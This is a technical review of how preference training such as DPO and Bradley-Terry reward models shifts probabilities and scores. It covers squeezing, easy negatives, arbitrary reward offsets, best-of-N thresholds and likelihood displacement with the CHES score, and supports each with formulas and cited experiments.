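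Nine of the fourteen were plausible answers: the preferred and rejected responses, three rephrasings of each, and the answer the model gave before training. Three were ordinary English that didn't answer the question, such as the preferred response to a different prompt. The last two were scrambled words. They also tracked what they call the greedy answer. To construct it, they took the token to which the model assigned the highest probability at each position in the preferred response, given the preceding words of that response.

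| Response | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Rises throughout | May rise at first, then falls; slowest of the first four rows |
| Rephrasings of the preferred response | Rise slightly, then fall | Fall faster than the preferred response |
| Rephrasings of the rejected response | Rise slightly, then fall | Fall faster still |
| Rejected | Rises slightly, then falls | Fastest of the first four rows |
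| Preferred response to another training prompt | Rises, but more slowly than the right one | Falls |
| Scrambled words | Fall from the start | Fall |
| Greedy answer | Rises | Rises faster |

Under supervised fine-tuning, the log-probability of the preferred response rose from about −130 to −90. Similar responses rose with it at first because of the shared parameters, but they lost probability to it later as the upward push weakened. Answers to other training prompts kept rising. Ren and Sutherland suggest this may contribute to hallucination, since a model could answer one question with phrases learned from another.

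The order of the four rates under DPO matches the formula's prediction. DPO directly pushes the preferred response up and the rejected response down, and it pushes the rephrasings of each in the same direction more weakly. These pushes don't explain why the scrambled words also fell, since the scrambled words resemble neither response. In one experiment, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a model on the preferred responses for ten epochs (passes through the data) and then switched to DPO at the same learning rate. Most of the tracked responses immediately began to fall much faster. The decline was also steeper after ten epochs of fine-tuning than after one. This fits the squeezing account, because longer fine-tuning makes the predictions more peaked and the rejected responses less likely.

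If nearly every response loses probability, some other response must gain it. Under DPO, the greedy answer's log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, a gain of 50, compared with 40 for the preferred response under supervised fine-tuning. Ren's thesis reports a similar rise when the measurement follows random text instead of the preferred response, so the effect isn't limited to contexts in the training data.

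Each token of the greedy answer is the likeliest continuation of the preferred response up to that point. The tokens needn't make sense in sequence, and the greedy answer isn't a text that the model would write. The likeliest token at a position can also change during training. The rise therefore means that the model's predictions became more concentrated, as squeezing should cause, but it doesn't show that any particular response became more likely. Some of the preferred response's tokens may already be the likeliest at their positions, and squeezing would make these more likely. The preferred response's losses should come from its other tokens.

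Ren and Sutherland also tried to weaken the effect. Before DPO, they fine-tuned a Qwen1.5 model with 1.8 billion parameters on both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones would no longer be unlikely when DPO began to lower them. As predicted, the probabilities of other responses fell more slowly during DPO. The probability of the greedy answer dropped sharply at first, because the rejected responses were now among the model's most likely outputs.

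GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku compared this model's answers with those of a model given ordinary fine-tuning and the same DPO training. Before DPO, the new model won about 47% of comparisons with either judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku, though after two epochs it had won only 52% with Claude 3 Haiku. The comparisons left out degenerate answers, such as endless repetitions of a phrase. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to make these more common and found fewer of them in the new model, so the win rates may understate the benefit. However, the new model was also fine-tuned on twice as many responses, so weaker squeezing may not be the only reason it did better. Ren warns that the method is risky if the rejected responses contain harmful material, because it first trains the model to produce them.

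### Easy negatives in vision-language models

A rejected response that the model already considers very unlikely is often called an easy negative. It teaches the model little, but the push against it can be strong and causes the most squeezing. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, studied this in a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. They point out that DPO's weighting reduces the push too slowly. When the modelled chance that the preferred response wins reaches 90%, the weight is still a fifth of its starting value.

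Their remedy, a form of gradient gating, is to multiply the rejected response's log ratio by a "cooling weight":

$$w = \sigma\left(\frac{\bar{\ell} - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

$\bar{\ell}$ is the rejected response's average log-probability per token under the current model. The floor $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ defaults to −3, and $\tau$, which controls how gradual the transition is, defaults to 1. A rejected response with an average of −1 keeps 88% of its weight, while one with an average of −6 keeps only 5%. Unlike the margin, the weight depends on how likely the response is now, so it is also small for responses that were very unlikely from the beginning. The paper combines the weight with a modified first stage of fine-tuning, meant to keep the model from becoming overconfident before DPO.

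Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 72 billion parameters, to caption photographs. To measure squeezing, they trained it on 10,000 simple examples and used 1,000 others to compare its predictions before and after training. With ordinary DPO, the most likely token often ended up with more than 80% of the probability, while with the cooling weight it stayed at 50 to 60%. The total variation distance (the share of probability that moved between options) was about 0.45 with ordinary DPO and 0.15 with the cooling weight. The calibration error (the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy) rose from 0.12 to 0.25 with ordinary DPO and stayed between 0.08 and 0.10 with the cooling weight.

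The captions also improved, scoring 142.6 with the new method and 137.2 with ordinary DPO on CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match those written by people. These results extend the evidence to a much larger model and to images. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the cooling weight, because the paper says that both methods in the squeezing comparison started from the same modified fine-tuning, but elsewhere gives the same figure of 0.45 for ordinary DPO after ordinary fine-tuning.

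The tests of individual components also suggest that the exact form of the weight matters less for caption quality than leaving out the easiest rejected captions. Replacing the weight with a constant lowered the CIDEr score by only 1.1 points, while training on all rejected captions, including the extremely easy ones that the full method filters out, lowered it by 5.2.

One result doesn't fit the squeezing account well. In the main experiments, another AI model wrote the rejected captions by slightly altering good ones. Zhang and colleagues also tried captions generated by the model being trained, using beam search, a procedure that looks for high-probability outputs. Lowering likely outputs should cause less squeezing, but ordinary DPO scored 135.5 with these captions, below the 136.8 of the fine-tuned model it started from. They attribute this to beam search producing simple, repetitive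 captions that are easy to reject. A caption can be easy to reject in this sense, because it is obviously poor, and still be one that the model is likely to write.

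## Reward models that know better but not good enough

A reward model's scores, unlike probabilities, don't have to sum to a fixed total, so lowering one doesn't require raising the others. But the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so it doesn't determine what a single score means.

Scores of 6 and 3 for two answers predict that a judge will choose the first 95% of the time, and so do scores of −3 and −6. The level can also differ from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that for any reward model $r$ and any function $C$ of the prompt,

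$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$$

fits the comparisons exactly as well as $r$ does.

More data doesn't remove this freedom. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from unlimited comparisons when the preferred answer is the best of $N$ samples and the rejected one is a separate random sample:

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{P_{\text{best}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

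Here $P_{\text{base}}$ is the chance of drawing the answer in one sample, $P_{\text{best}}$ is the chance that it is the best of $N$, and $c(x)$ is arbitrary. The formula ranks answers correctly, but if an answer is rare and beats all the others, the ratio is close to $N$ whether the answer is excellent or just the least bad. With $N = 8$, either answer would score about $2.1 + c(x)$.

### How training moves the two scores

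The invariance doesn't determine whether training lowers rejected scores more than it raises preferred ones, so this has to be measured. In DPO, the main reason to expect the larger drop is the ceiling on log-probabilities, which doesn't apply to reward scores.

In the usual design, the score is $r = w \cdot h + b$. The vector $h$ is the network's final-layer representation of the prompt and response, and training adjusts the weights $w$. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, derive the update that one pair produces. For the weights $w$ it is

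$$\Delta w = \eta\,(1 - \sigma(m))\,(h^+ - h^-)$$

where $m$ is the margin. The constant $b$ cancels, so the Bradley-Terry loss never trains it. If $h^+$ and $h^-$ point in very different directions, this step raises the preferred score and lowers the rejected one. If they point in nearly the same direction, both scores rise when $h^+$ is the longer vector and both fall when $h^-$ is. The margin widens in every case.

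Ranking accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, can't distinguish these cases. That would require plotting the average scores of preferred and rejected answers separately during training, as Ren and Sutherland did for log-probabilities under DPO. Without such plots, it remains unclear whether reward models learn mainly by lowering the scores of rejected answers.

The same formula shows another problem, which Xie and colleagues call representation-distance bias. The size of the update is the prediction error, $1 - \sigma(m)$, times the distance between $h^+$ and $h^-$. Suppose a model scores the two answers equally in each of two pairs, but the distance is 1 in one pair and 10 in the other. The second pair produces a weight update ten times as large, which widens that pair's margin a hundred times as much. But the close pair may matter more, for example if it consists of a correct program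 and a copy with one logical error.

Xie and colleagues confirmed the effect by grouping pairs with nearly equal prediction errors. Within each group, the gradients grew with distance. They also compared the categories of RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and gradients.

Their remedy, NormBT, weights each pair's loss by the recent average distance divided by the pair's own distance. They trained two small models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning category rose in all four settings:

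| Base model | Training data | Bradley-Terry | NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Unified-Feedback | 75.4% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Unified-Feedback | 71.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma 2B | Skywork | 77.5% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Skywork | 67.1% | 74.6% |

Average accuracy over all categories rose by only 1.2 to 1.7 points, and in the last setting the model got slightly worse at chat and safety pairs. Without the running average, overall accuracy in the first setting fell to 67.8%, below the 72.3% of plain Bradley-Terry training. Gradient clipping, a common way to cap the size of updates, achieved about half of the reasoning gain in that setting. NormBT improves the ranking of similar answers, but its loss still depends only on the margin, so it doesn't constrain the overall level of the scores.

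### When the offset is harmless

In standard RLHF, an arbitrary offset for each prompt does no harm. Adding $C(x)$ to the reward in the penalized objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) + C(x)\big] - \beta D_{\text{KL}} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big) + \mathbb{E}\big[C(x)\big]$$

The last term doesn't depend on how the language model responds, so the same model maximizes the objective with or without it.

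The offset could still make individual training steps noisier. Many reinforcement learning methods avoid this by subtracting a baseline from the reward. *MMR1* (2025) notes that a baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and that the noise is lowest when the baseline equals the average reward for that prompt. Subtracting this average also removes the offset.

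Choosing the best of several answers to one prompt doesn't depend on the offset either. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, go further and argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. That is enough for picking the best answer, but training with a KL penalty also depends on the gaps between scores. Doubling every score has the same effect on the optimal model as halving $\beta$. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) distinguishes a reward model's accuracy, which depends only on order, from its reward variance, which measures how far apart it scores the answers the language model is likely to give.

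The objection therefore holds for the offset in ordinary RLHF, but not when someone interprets a score on its own or compares scores from different prompts or reward models.

### Where it matters

In best-of-$N$ selection, a language model writes $N$ answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. If all the answers are bad, it picks the least bad one, and the score doesn't show that the answer is bad, because it could as easily be 6 as −3. For uses such as blocking unsafe answers or routing questions between models, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends a separate calibration step that converts scores into probabilities.

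A threshold fitted to one dataset may not suit another. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested six reward models with seven to eight billion parameters, three trained on preference pairs and three on ratings. They set a threshold to keep the top 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer, a collection of responses that people rated for helpfulness. It kept 26 to 35% in the other half. In HelpSteer's successor, HelpSteer2, it kept 46 to 60% for five of the six models. The responses in HelpSteer2 may be better, so this doesn't prove that the offsets had drifted. Thresholds carried over better when they were chosen to limit the share of poor responses, which stayed within five percentage points for four of the six models.

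Offsets also interfere with combining several reward models. Suppose three of them score answers A and B as follows:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 2 | 1 |
| Second model | 6 | 5 |
| Third model | −9 | −8 |

Two of the three models prefer A. A cautious developer might judge each answer by its lowest score, but then B wins with −8 against A's −9, only because the third model's scores are low. Averaging would avoid this, since the offsets add the same amount to both answers. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to use medians as well as averages, so they added a small penalty, $\eta\,(r^+ + r^-)^2$, which pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. The penalty doesn't make the models agree. When reward models from different pretraining runs ranked 16 answers to the same prompt, they picked different winners more than half the time. Offsets can't explain that disagreement, because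 they don't affect the ranking within a prompt.

Filtering training data is harder for a reward model because it requires comparing answers to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each and kept the 30% of responses that a reward model scored highest. The kept responses had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, depending on the reward model. Choosing at random would have given an average of 2.83, and choosing by the human ratings themselves would have given 3.73.

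They then removed the offsets by subtracting the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt. This left the ranking within each prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the kept responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, with the largest drop for a model trained on preference pairs. So the offsets aren't random, even though the loss doesn't constrain them. The network computes every score with the same parameters, and it tends to give higher scores on prompts whose answers people also rated higher.

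Most of the errors are still in the offsets. A better division of places between prompts could have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points without changing any model's ranking within prompts. Correcting that ranking as well would have added only 0.04 to 0.06 points. On HelpSteer2, where average human ratings hardly differed between prompts, 34 to 64% of the variance in the models' scores was between prompts.

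### Letting judges reject every answer

The most direct way to learn whether an answer is acceptable is to ask the judges. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) does this by adding an outside option to each comparison, so that judges can say that none of the answers is acceptable. An earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, offered a similar label but discarded the examples that received it.

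Rho and Lee's choice model comes from economics. It assumes that a judge values each option at its score plus random noise and takes the highest. With noise from a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities form a softmax. The outside option also has a score, and only differences count, so one can subtract it from all the others and set it to zero. For answers $y_1, \dots, y_J$, this gives

$$P(\text{choose } y_i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

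where the 1 in the denominator is $e^0$, for the outside option. The two pairs of scores from the start now make different predictions:

| Scores | First answer | Second answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| −3 and −6 | 4.7% | 0.2% | 95.0% |

The outside option is an anchor. Rearranging the formula gives

$$R(x,y_i) = \log P(\text{choose } y_i) - \log P(\text{choose none})$$

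so a positive score means that judges would choose the answer over rejecting everything more often than not. The standard is specific to each prompt, since judges may tolerate small errors in a poem that they wouldn't in a factual answer. Two answers with equal scores on different prompts are therefore equally acceptable but not necessarily equally good.

The meaning of a score depends on how often judges reject every answer, so developers shouldn't rebalance the data. If judges choose "none" half the time and developers cut these cases to a quarter of the dataset, every learned score rises by about 1.1. An answer with a true score of −1 would then score about 0.1 and appear acceptable.

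Even if a score of zero separates good answers from bad ones, best-of-$N$ selection isn't safe, because the scores are estimates and picking the highest favours overestimates. Suppose every answer to a hard prompt is bad and the reward model wrongly scores 5% of them above zero. The best of 32 answers will then score above zero 81% of the time, compared with 5% for a single answer.

Rho and Lee's sampling procedure deals with this in two ways. It generates answers in small batches and stops once the best so far clears a threshold, and the threshold rises with the number of answers generated. To set it, they collect scores on hard prompts, where acceptable answers are rare. Let $F(r)$ be the share of these scores at or below $r$. The threshold $\tau_N$ for $N$ answers satisfies

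$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0)$$

This makes the best of $N$ answers as likely to fail the test as a single answer is to score below zero. If 95% of answers to hard prompts score below zero, the threshold for 32 answers is the 99.84th percentile. If no answer passes, the system can decline to respond or hand the question to a person.

The test used film reviews. The 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3 continued the openings of negative reviews, and a sentiment classifier's score was taken as the true positivity of each continuation. A simulated judge then made noisy choices among two continuations and the outside option. The reward model learned from 10,000 of these choices.

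With one sample per prompt, the model approved 104 unacceptable continuations. With the best of 32, it approved 210, even though average true quality had improved. Two batches of 16 with the rising threshold reduced this to 63, and the share of unacceptable selections that passed fell from 54% to 16%. But the model also rejected 548 acceptable selections, up from 74, so the share of acceptable selections it approved fell from 95% to 66%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the rejected cases. With the threshold fixed at zero, the batches took an average of 6.2 seconds instead of 8.0, but the model approved 225 unacceptable continuations.

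The simulated judges were easier to model than people because their noise had exactly the distribution the reward model assumes. The outside option also had a true score of zero on every prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether the method can learn standards that vary between prompts.

### Ratings, classifiers and centering

Other training methods also fix the level, but the level doesn't always carry information about quality:

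| Training method | What sets the level for each prompt |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Nothing in the loss |
| Bradley-Terry with each pair centred on zero | Zero, whether the answers are good or bad |
| Classifying answers as preferred or rejected | The same target for every pair, good or bad |
| Regression on ratings | The average human rating |
| Outside option | How readily judges reject all the answers |

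Regression trains the model to reproduce a rating $h$ by minimizing the squared error $(r - h)^2$. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split this loss into two parts. For $n$ responses to one prompt with errors $e_j = r_j - h_j$, it equals

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar{e})^2 + (\bar{r} - \bar{h})^2$$

where bars denote averages over the responses. The first part is shift-invariant. The second part is an anchor, which ties the average score to the average rating.

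This let them test the anchor on its own. They trained versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on HelpSteer, using the full loss, only the relative part, or the full loss with the average ratings shuffled between prompts. Each model then selected the top 30% of responses to new prompts. At the larger size, the model trained on the full loss selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than those chosen by the model trained on the relative part alone, and 0.11 higher than those chosen by the shuffled version. Results were similar at the smaller size, and the full loss did better with all five random seeds at both sizes. But the model trained on the relative part alone was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt, at 76.1% against 75.3%, so a developer who went by ranking accuracy would have chosen the worse model for selecting data.

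In a separate experiment on HelpSteer2, the larger regression model selected responses rated 0.18 points higher than those a Bradley-Terry model selected, though both models ranked about 75% of held-out pairs correctly. But regression needs ratings, which people give less consistently than comparisons.

Regression models also do well on ranking benchmarks. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* that such models have topped RewardBench several times. They trained 40 chat models with each method. Their regression models predicted separate ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, but RewardBench needs a single score, so they combined the ratings using the weights that ranked the most validation pairs correctly. The benchmark therefore measures how well the scores order answers, not their absolute level.

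Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary binary classifier as an alternative to the Bradley-Terry model. The classifier labels each answer separately as preferred or rejected, so it isn't shift-invariant. But its training labels still come from comparisons, so a poor answer is labeled preferred if its partner was worse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a similar model, a regression with a target of 1 for preferred answers and 0 for rejected ones. The targets average one half for every pair, however good or bad the answers are. This model ranked 75.3% of held-out pairs correctly, but only 13% of the variance in its scores was between prompts, the lowest share among their models of that size.

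Sun and colleagues also recommend comparing answers to different prompts. Each such comparison involves the difference between the two prompts' offsets, so enough comparisons would leave only one free constant for the whole model. Scores would then be comparable across prompts, but there would still be no natural threshold between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

Centering during training has a more limited purpose. Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty makes scores from several reward models easier to combine. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) pull the sum of the scores in a training batch towards zero, mainly to prevent extreme scores and reduce over-optimization. When Xie and colleagues tried this method, its average RewardBench accuracy was 72.2%, practically the same as for plain Bradley-Terry training, which is unsurprising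 because RewardBench only tests rankings.

It is less certain that better selection produces better language models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used DPO to train two models, one on data filtered by raw scores and the other on data filtered by scores with each prompt's average subtracted. They won 50 to 51% of comparisons with the original model, and AI judges did not prefer either model's answers to the other's. The test was too weak to rule out a difference, because neither model had clearly improved and the judges often changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

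## Why DPO can make the preferred answer less likely

The level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, which does no harm in ordinary RLHF. In DPO, however, the scores come from the language model's own log-probabilities, so if both scores in a pair fall, the model becomes less likely to write either answer.

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) traces this observation to training curves that Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, put online in 2023. Several groups reported it in 2024. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The log-probability of the preferred solutions fell during training, especially if they had first fine-tuned the model on those solutions. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B to summarize Reddit posts and saw the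 log-probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected summaries fall. Pal and colleagues produced the effect with pairs whose answers differed in only a few tokens.

DPO doesn't always make the preferred answer less likely. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that the log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers fell when they trained a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters on AlpacaFarm, a public preference dataset. When they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the preferred answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

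Later work found the effect in more settings. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred answers lose probability on test prompts as well as training examples. *ACPO* (2026) reports that in vision-language training, the preferred response's score rises briefly and then declines steadily. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on how the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers tend to fall.

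### Likelihood displacement

The name comes from Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*. By their definition, likelihood displacement has occurred if training has lowered the preference loss and

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D} \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y^+ \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D} \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y^+ \mid x)$$

where $D$ is the set of training pairs. In words, the average log-probability of the preferred responses is lower after training than before. The same definition applies to a single pair if one leaves out the averaging.

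The average can fall even when some preferred responses become more likely. In a dataset of two pairs, if one preferred response gains 5 units of log-probability and the other loses 8, displacement has occurred in the dataset but only in one pair. The definition doesn't involve the rejected response, so displacement is different from ranking the pair wrongly. The preferred response often remains the more likely of the two.

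### One prompt and two words

Most early reports came from training on many pairs of long answers, which makes it hard to tell what caused the preferred answer's probability to fall. Razin and colleagues therefore reduced the problem to a single prompt with two one-token answers.

The experiments used three open models, OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Each prompt asked the model whether it would say a particular statement. The statements came from a dataset about personality traits and concerned whether the ends justify the means. The models first had one pass of supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 of these prompts. The answers were single words, such as "No" or "Never" for statements that expressed the trait and "Yes" or "Sure" for those that rejected it.

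Razin and colleagues then picked one prompt at random and ran 100 steps of DPO on it, with $\beta = 0.1$. They did this ten times for each pair of words and discarded any run in which the loss rose at some step, which left at least five runs per pair. The table gives averages over the remaining runs:

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Largest fall of the preferred token | Change from the start to step 100 |
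|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | No large gain |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | No large gain |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | +0.86 |

Each of these falls is the largest drop between any two steps of a run, and the preferred token's probability had often risen a long way first. In four of the six cases, the token was still more likely after 100 steps than at the start, so those runs don't meet the definition of displacement if only the start and end are compared. They do show that the preferred token can become less likely while the loss keeps improving. In the other two cases, the token lost nearly all the probability it had reached.

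When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability that "Yes" lost went to other spellings of the same word, which makes little difference to a reader. A word with a leading space or a lowercase first letter is a separate token, and two such spellings of "yes" had gained a combined 0.95 in probability by step 100.

OLMo-1B behaved differently when trained to prefer "No" over "Never". After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average and was among the three biggest gainers in all eight of the remaining runs. So training the model to prefer one negative answer to another had made the positive answer more likely. But by step 25, " no" with a leading space had gained 0.90, and "Yes" was no longer among the top three. In the other settings, words with a different meaning from the preferred one were less common among the top gainers. When Gemma-2B was trained on the same preference,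 for example, "yes" was among them after five steps in two of ten runs and "Yeah" in one.

The preferred answer also became less likely with IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever wider one. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" again fell from 0.88 to 0.01, but most of the other falls were smaller than with DPO. Razin and colleagues had to use a learning rate ten times lower for IPO, so the sizes of the falls aren't directly comparable.

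### How training can favour a third word

In the earlier softmax example, training could move each logit separately, so raising "coffee" and lowering "milk" in the same context always made "coffee" more likely. Razin and colleagues prove the same for a model in which DPO trains only the last layer. So when DPO makes the preferred answer less likely, the cause must involve something that moves the logits together.

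A language model first turns the prompt into a vector $h$, called the hidden embedding. It then computes the logit of each token $k$ as the inner product $\langle W_k, h \rangle$, where $W_k$ is the token's own vector, called its unembedding. The inner product is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and it is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way.

The analysis treats $h$ and the unembeddings as directly trainable. With $W_+$ for the preferred token and $W_-$ for the rejected one, a DPO step then makes three changes:

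$$W_+ \leftarrow W_+ + \eta h, \qquad W_- \leftarrow W_- - \eta h, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \eta\,(W_+ - W_-)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate times the weight that DPO gives the pair. The first two changes raise the preferred logit and lower the rejected one, as in the coffee example. The third moves the hidden embedding, which changes every token's logit. It changes token $k$'s logit by about $\eta \langle W_k, W_+ - W_- \rangle$, so tokens whose unembeddings point in the direction of $W_+ - W_-$ gain the most.

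An invented example shows how this can favour the opposite answer. Suppose each word's unembedding has two coordinates, which measure how affirmative the word is and how common it is as a reply. "No" is $(-3, 3)$, "Yes" is $(3, 3)$, and "Never", which is more emphatic and less common, is $(-6, 0)$. The hidden embedding starts at $(-0.3, 1.2)$, and one step with $\eta = 0.1$ trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never".

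| | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 4.50 | 4.68 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Never (rejected) | 1.80 | −0.18 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Yes | 2.70 | 4.50 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is $(3, 3)$, which is also the vector for "Yes". "Never" is the stronger negative, so moving away from it means moving towards "Yes". The logit of "No" rises slightly, but that of "Yes" rises ten times as much, so "No" becomes less likely. The margin still widens because the log-probability of "Never" falls further than that of "No".

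The general result for one pair of single-token answers is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) = w\Big[\,m - (1 - \pi_+ + \pi_-)\,\langle W_+, W_- \rangle - \sum_{k \neq +,-} \pi_k\, \langle W_k, W_+ - W_- \rangle \Big]$$

where $\pi_+$, $\pi_-$ and $\pi_k$ are the current probabilities of the preferred, the rejected and any other token. The weight $w$ is positive, and $m$ consists of squared vector lengths, so it is never negative and always pushes the preferred token up. The next term pulls it down if the two answers have similar unembeddings. The last term pulls it down if other tokens that are already likely point in the direction of the difference. At the start of the example, the bracket is $5.7 - 4.4 - 2.4 = -1.1$, so "No" begins to fall at once.

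"Similar" here describes the model's vectors for the answers, not their meanings. "Yes" and "No" are opposites, but both are short, common replies to a question. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell steeply.

Razin and colleagues checked the geometry in the real models by splitting $W_+ - W_-$ into a part along the preferred token's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was larger for all six combinations of model and words, which helps explain how unrelated tokens can gain probability. But its relative size doesn't predict how far the preferred token's probability falls. Gemma-2B with "No" over "Never" had the greatest contrast, with a perpendicular part of 3.14 and a parallel part of 0.16, but the smallest fall in the table.

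### From single tokens to long answers

All positions in a text share the same unembedding vectors. When training lowers the probability of a token at one position in the rejected answer, it changes those vectors by multiples of that position's hidden embedding. This also changes the logits at positions in the preferred answer, strongly where the hidden embeddings are similar. So for long answers, the change in the preferred answer's probability depends on the hidden embeddings as well as the unembeddings of the first tokens on which the answers differ.

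The exact formula compares every position of the preferred answer with every position of the rejected answer, and also with every position of the preferred answer itself. Each inner product has a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's predictions at the two positions. On average, more than 69% of these coefficients were positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues examined. They simplified by setting them all to one, which gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

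$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \Big\langle \sum_k h_k^+,\; \sum_{k'} h_{k'}^- \Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_k h_k^+ \Big\rVert^2$$

Here $h_k^+$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred answer, and $h_{k'}^-$ is the same for the $k'$-th token of the rejected answer. The first term measures how strongly training against the rejected answer also lowers the probability of the preferred one. The second measures how strongly training toward the preferred answer raises its probability. A high score therefore predicts that the preferred answer will become less likely. Computing the scores takes one pass of the model over the dataset and no training.

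To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm by CHES. They took five subsets of 512 pairs each, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles, and trained each model separately on each subset for one epoch. After each run, they measured the change in the average log-probability of the preferred answers in that subset.

On UltraFeedback, the subsets ranked exactly as predicted. The higher a subset's CHES score, the more the probability of its preferred answers fell, and in subsets with low scores it rose. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO.

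They ran the same test with two other measures of similarity: edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one answer into the other, and the inner product of the two answers' last hidden embeddings. Pal and colleagues had linked edit distance to the effect, but neither measure predicted when the preferred answers would become less likely. In almost all the subsets chosen with these measures, the preferred answers became more likely, and in the few exceptions the decreases were small. Similar wording is neither necessary nor sufficient for two answers to cause displacement.

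CHES partly captures length. Nearly all the inner products between hidden embeddings are positive (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so each extra token in the rejected answer adds to the first term. Suppose every hidden embedding were the same vector of length one. A preferred answer of 10 tokens and a rejected one of 20 would then score $200 - 100 = 100$, while swapping their lengths would give $200 - 400 = -200$. The pairs with high scores did tend to have longer rejected answers.

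A fair test would include the difference in length as a third rival measure, because a longer rejected answer also has more tokens for training to make less likely. Razin and colleagues didn't report such a test. They defined a version of the score that averages over positions instead of summing, and used it to filter training data in their experiment on refusing unsafe requests. In the example just given, both values of this averaged score would be zero.

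The theory has other limits. It describes only the direction of change at each moment, not where training ends, and this matters because many of the falls in probability with one-token answers were temporary. It also treats the hidden embedding of each context as free to move independently, whereas a real network computes all of them with shared parameters. For long answers, it doesn't give a simple description of which other responses gain probability.

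Still, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) supports similarity in the model's representations as an explanation, since it also connects displacement with pairs that are similar under model-dependent measures.

### Other explanations

By the time Razin and colleagues published, others had proposed several causes. The one-token runs are a useful test because most of those causes were absent:

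| Proposed cause | In the one-token runs |
|---|---|
| Too little capacity for the number of pairs | One pair, and up to eight billion parameters |
| Interference from other pairs | No other pairs |
| Long answers with many tokens in common | One token each, and never the same one |
| Supervised fine-tuning before DPO | Falls with and without it |
| Unequal gradients on the two probabilities | Present |

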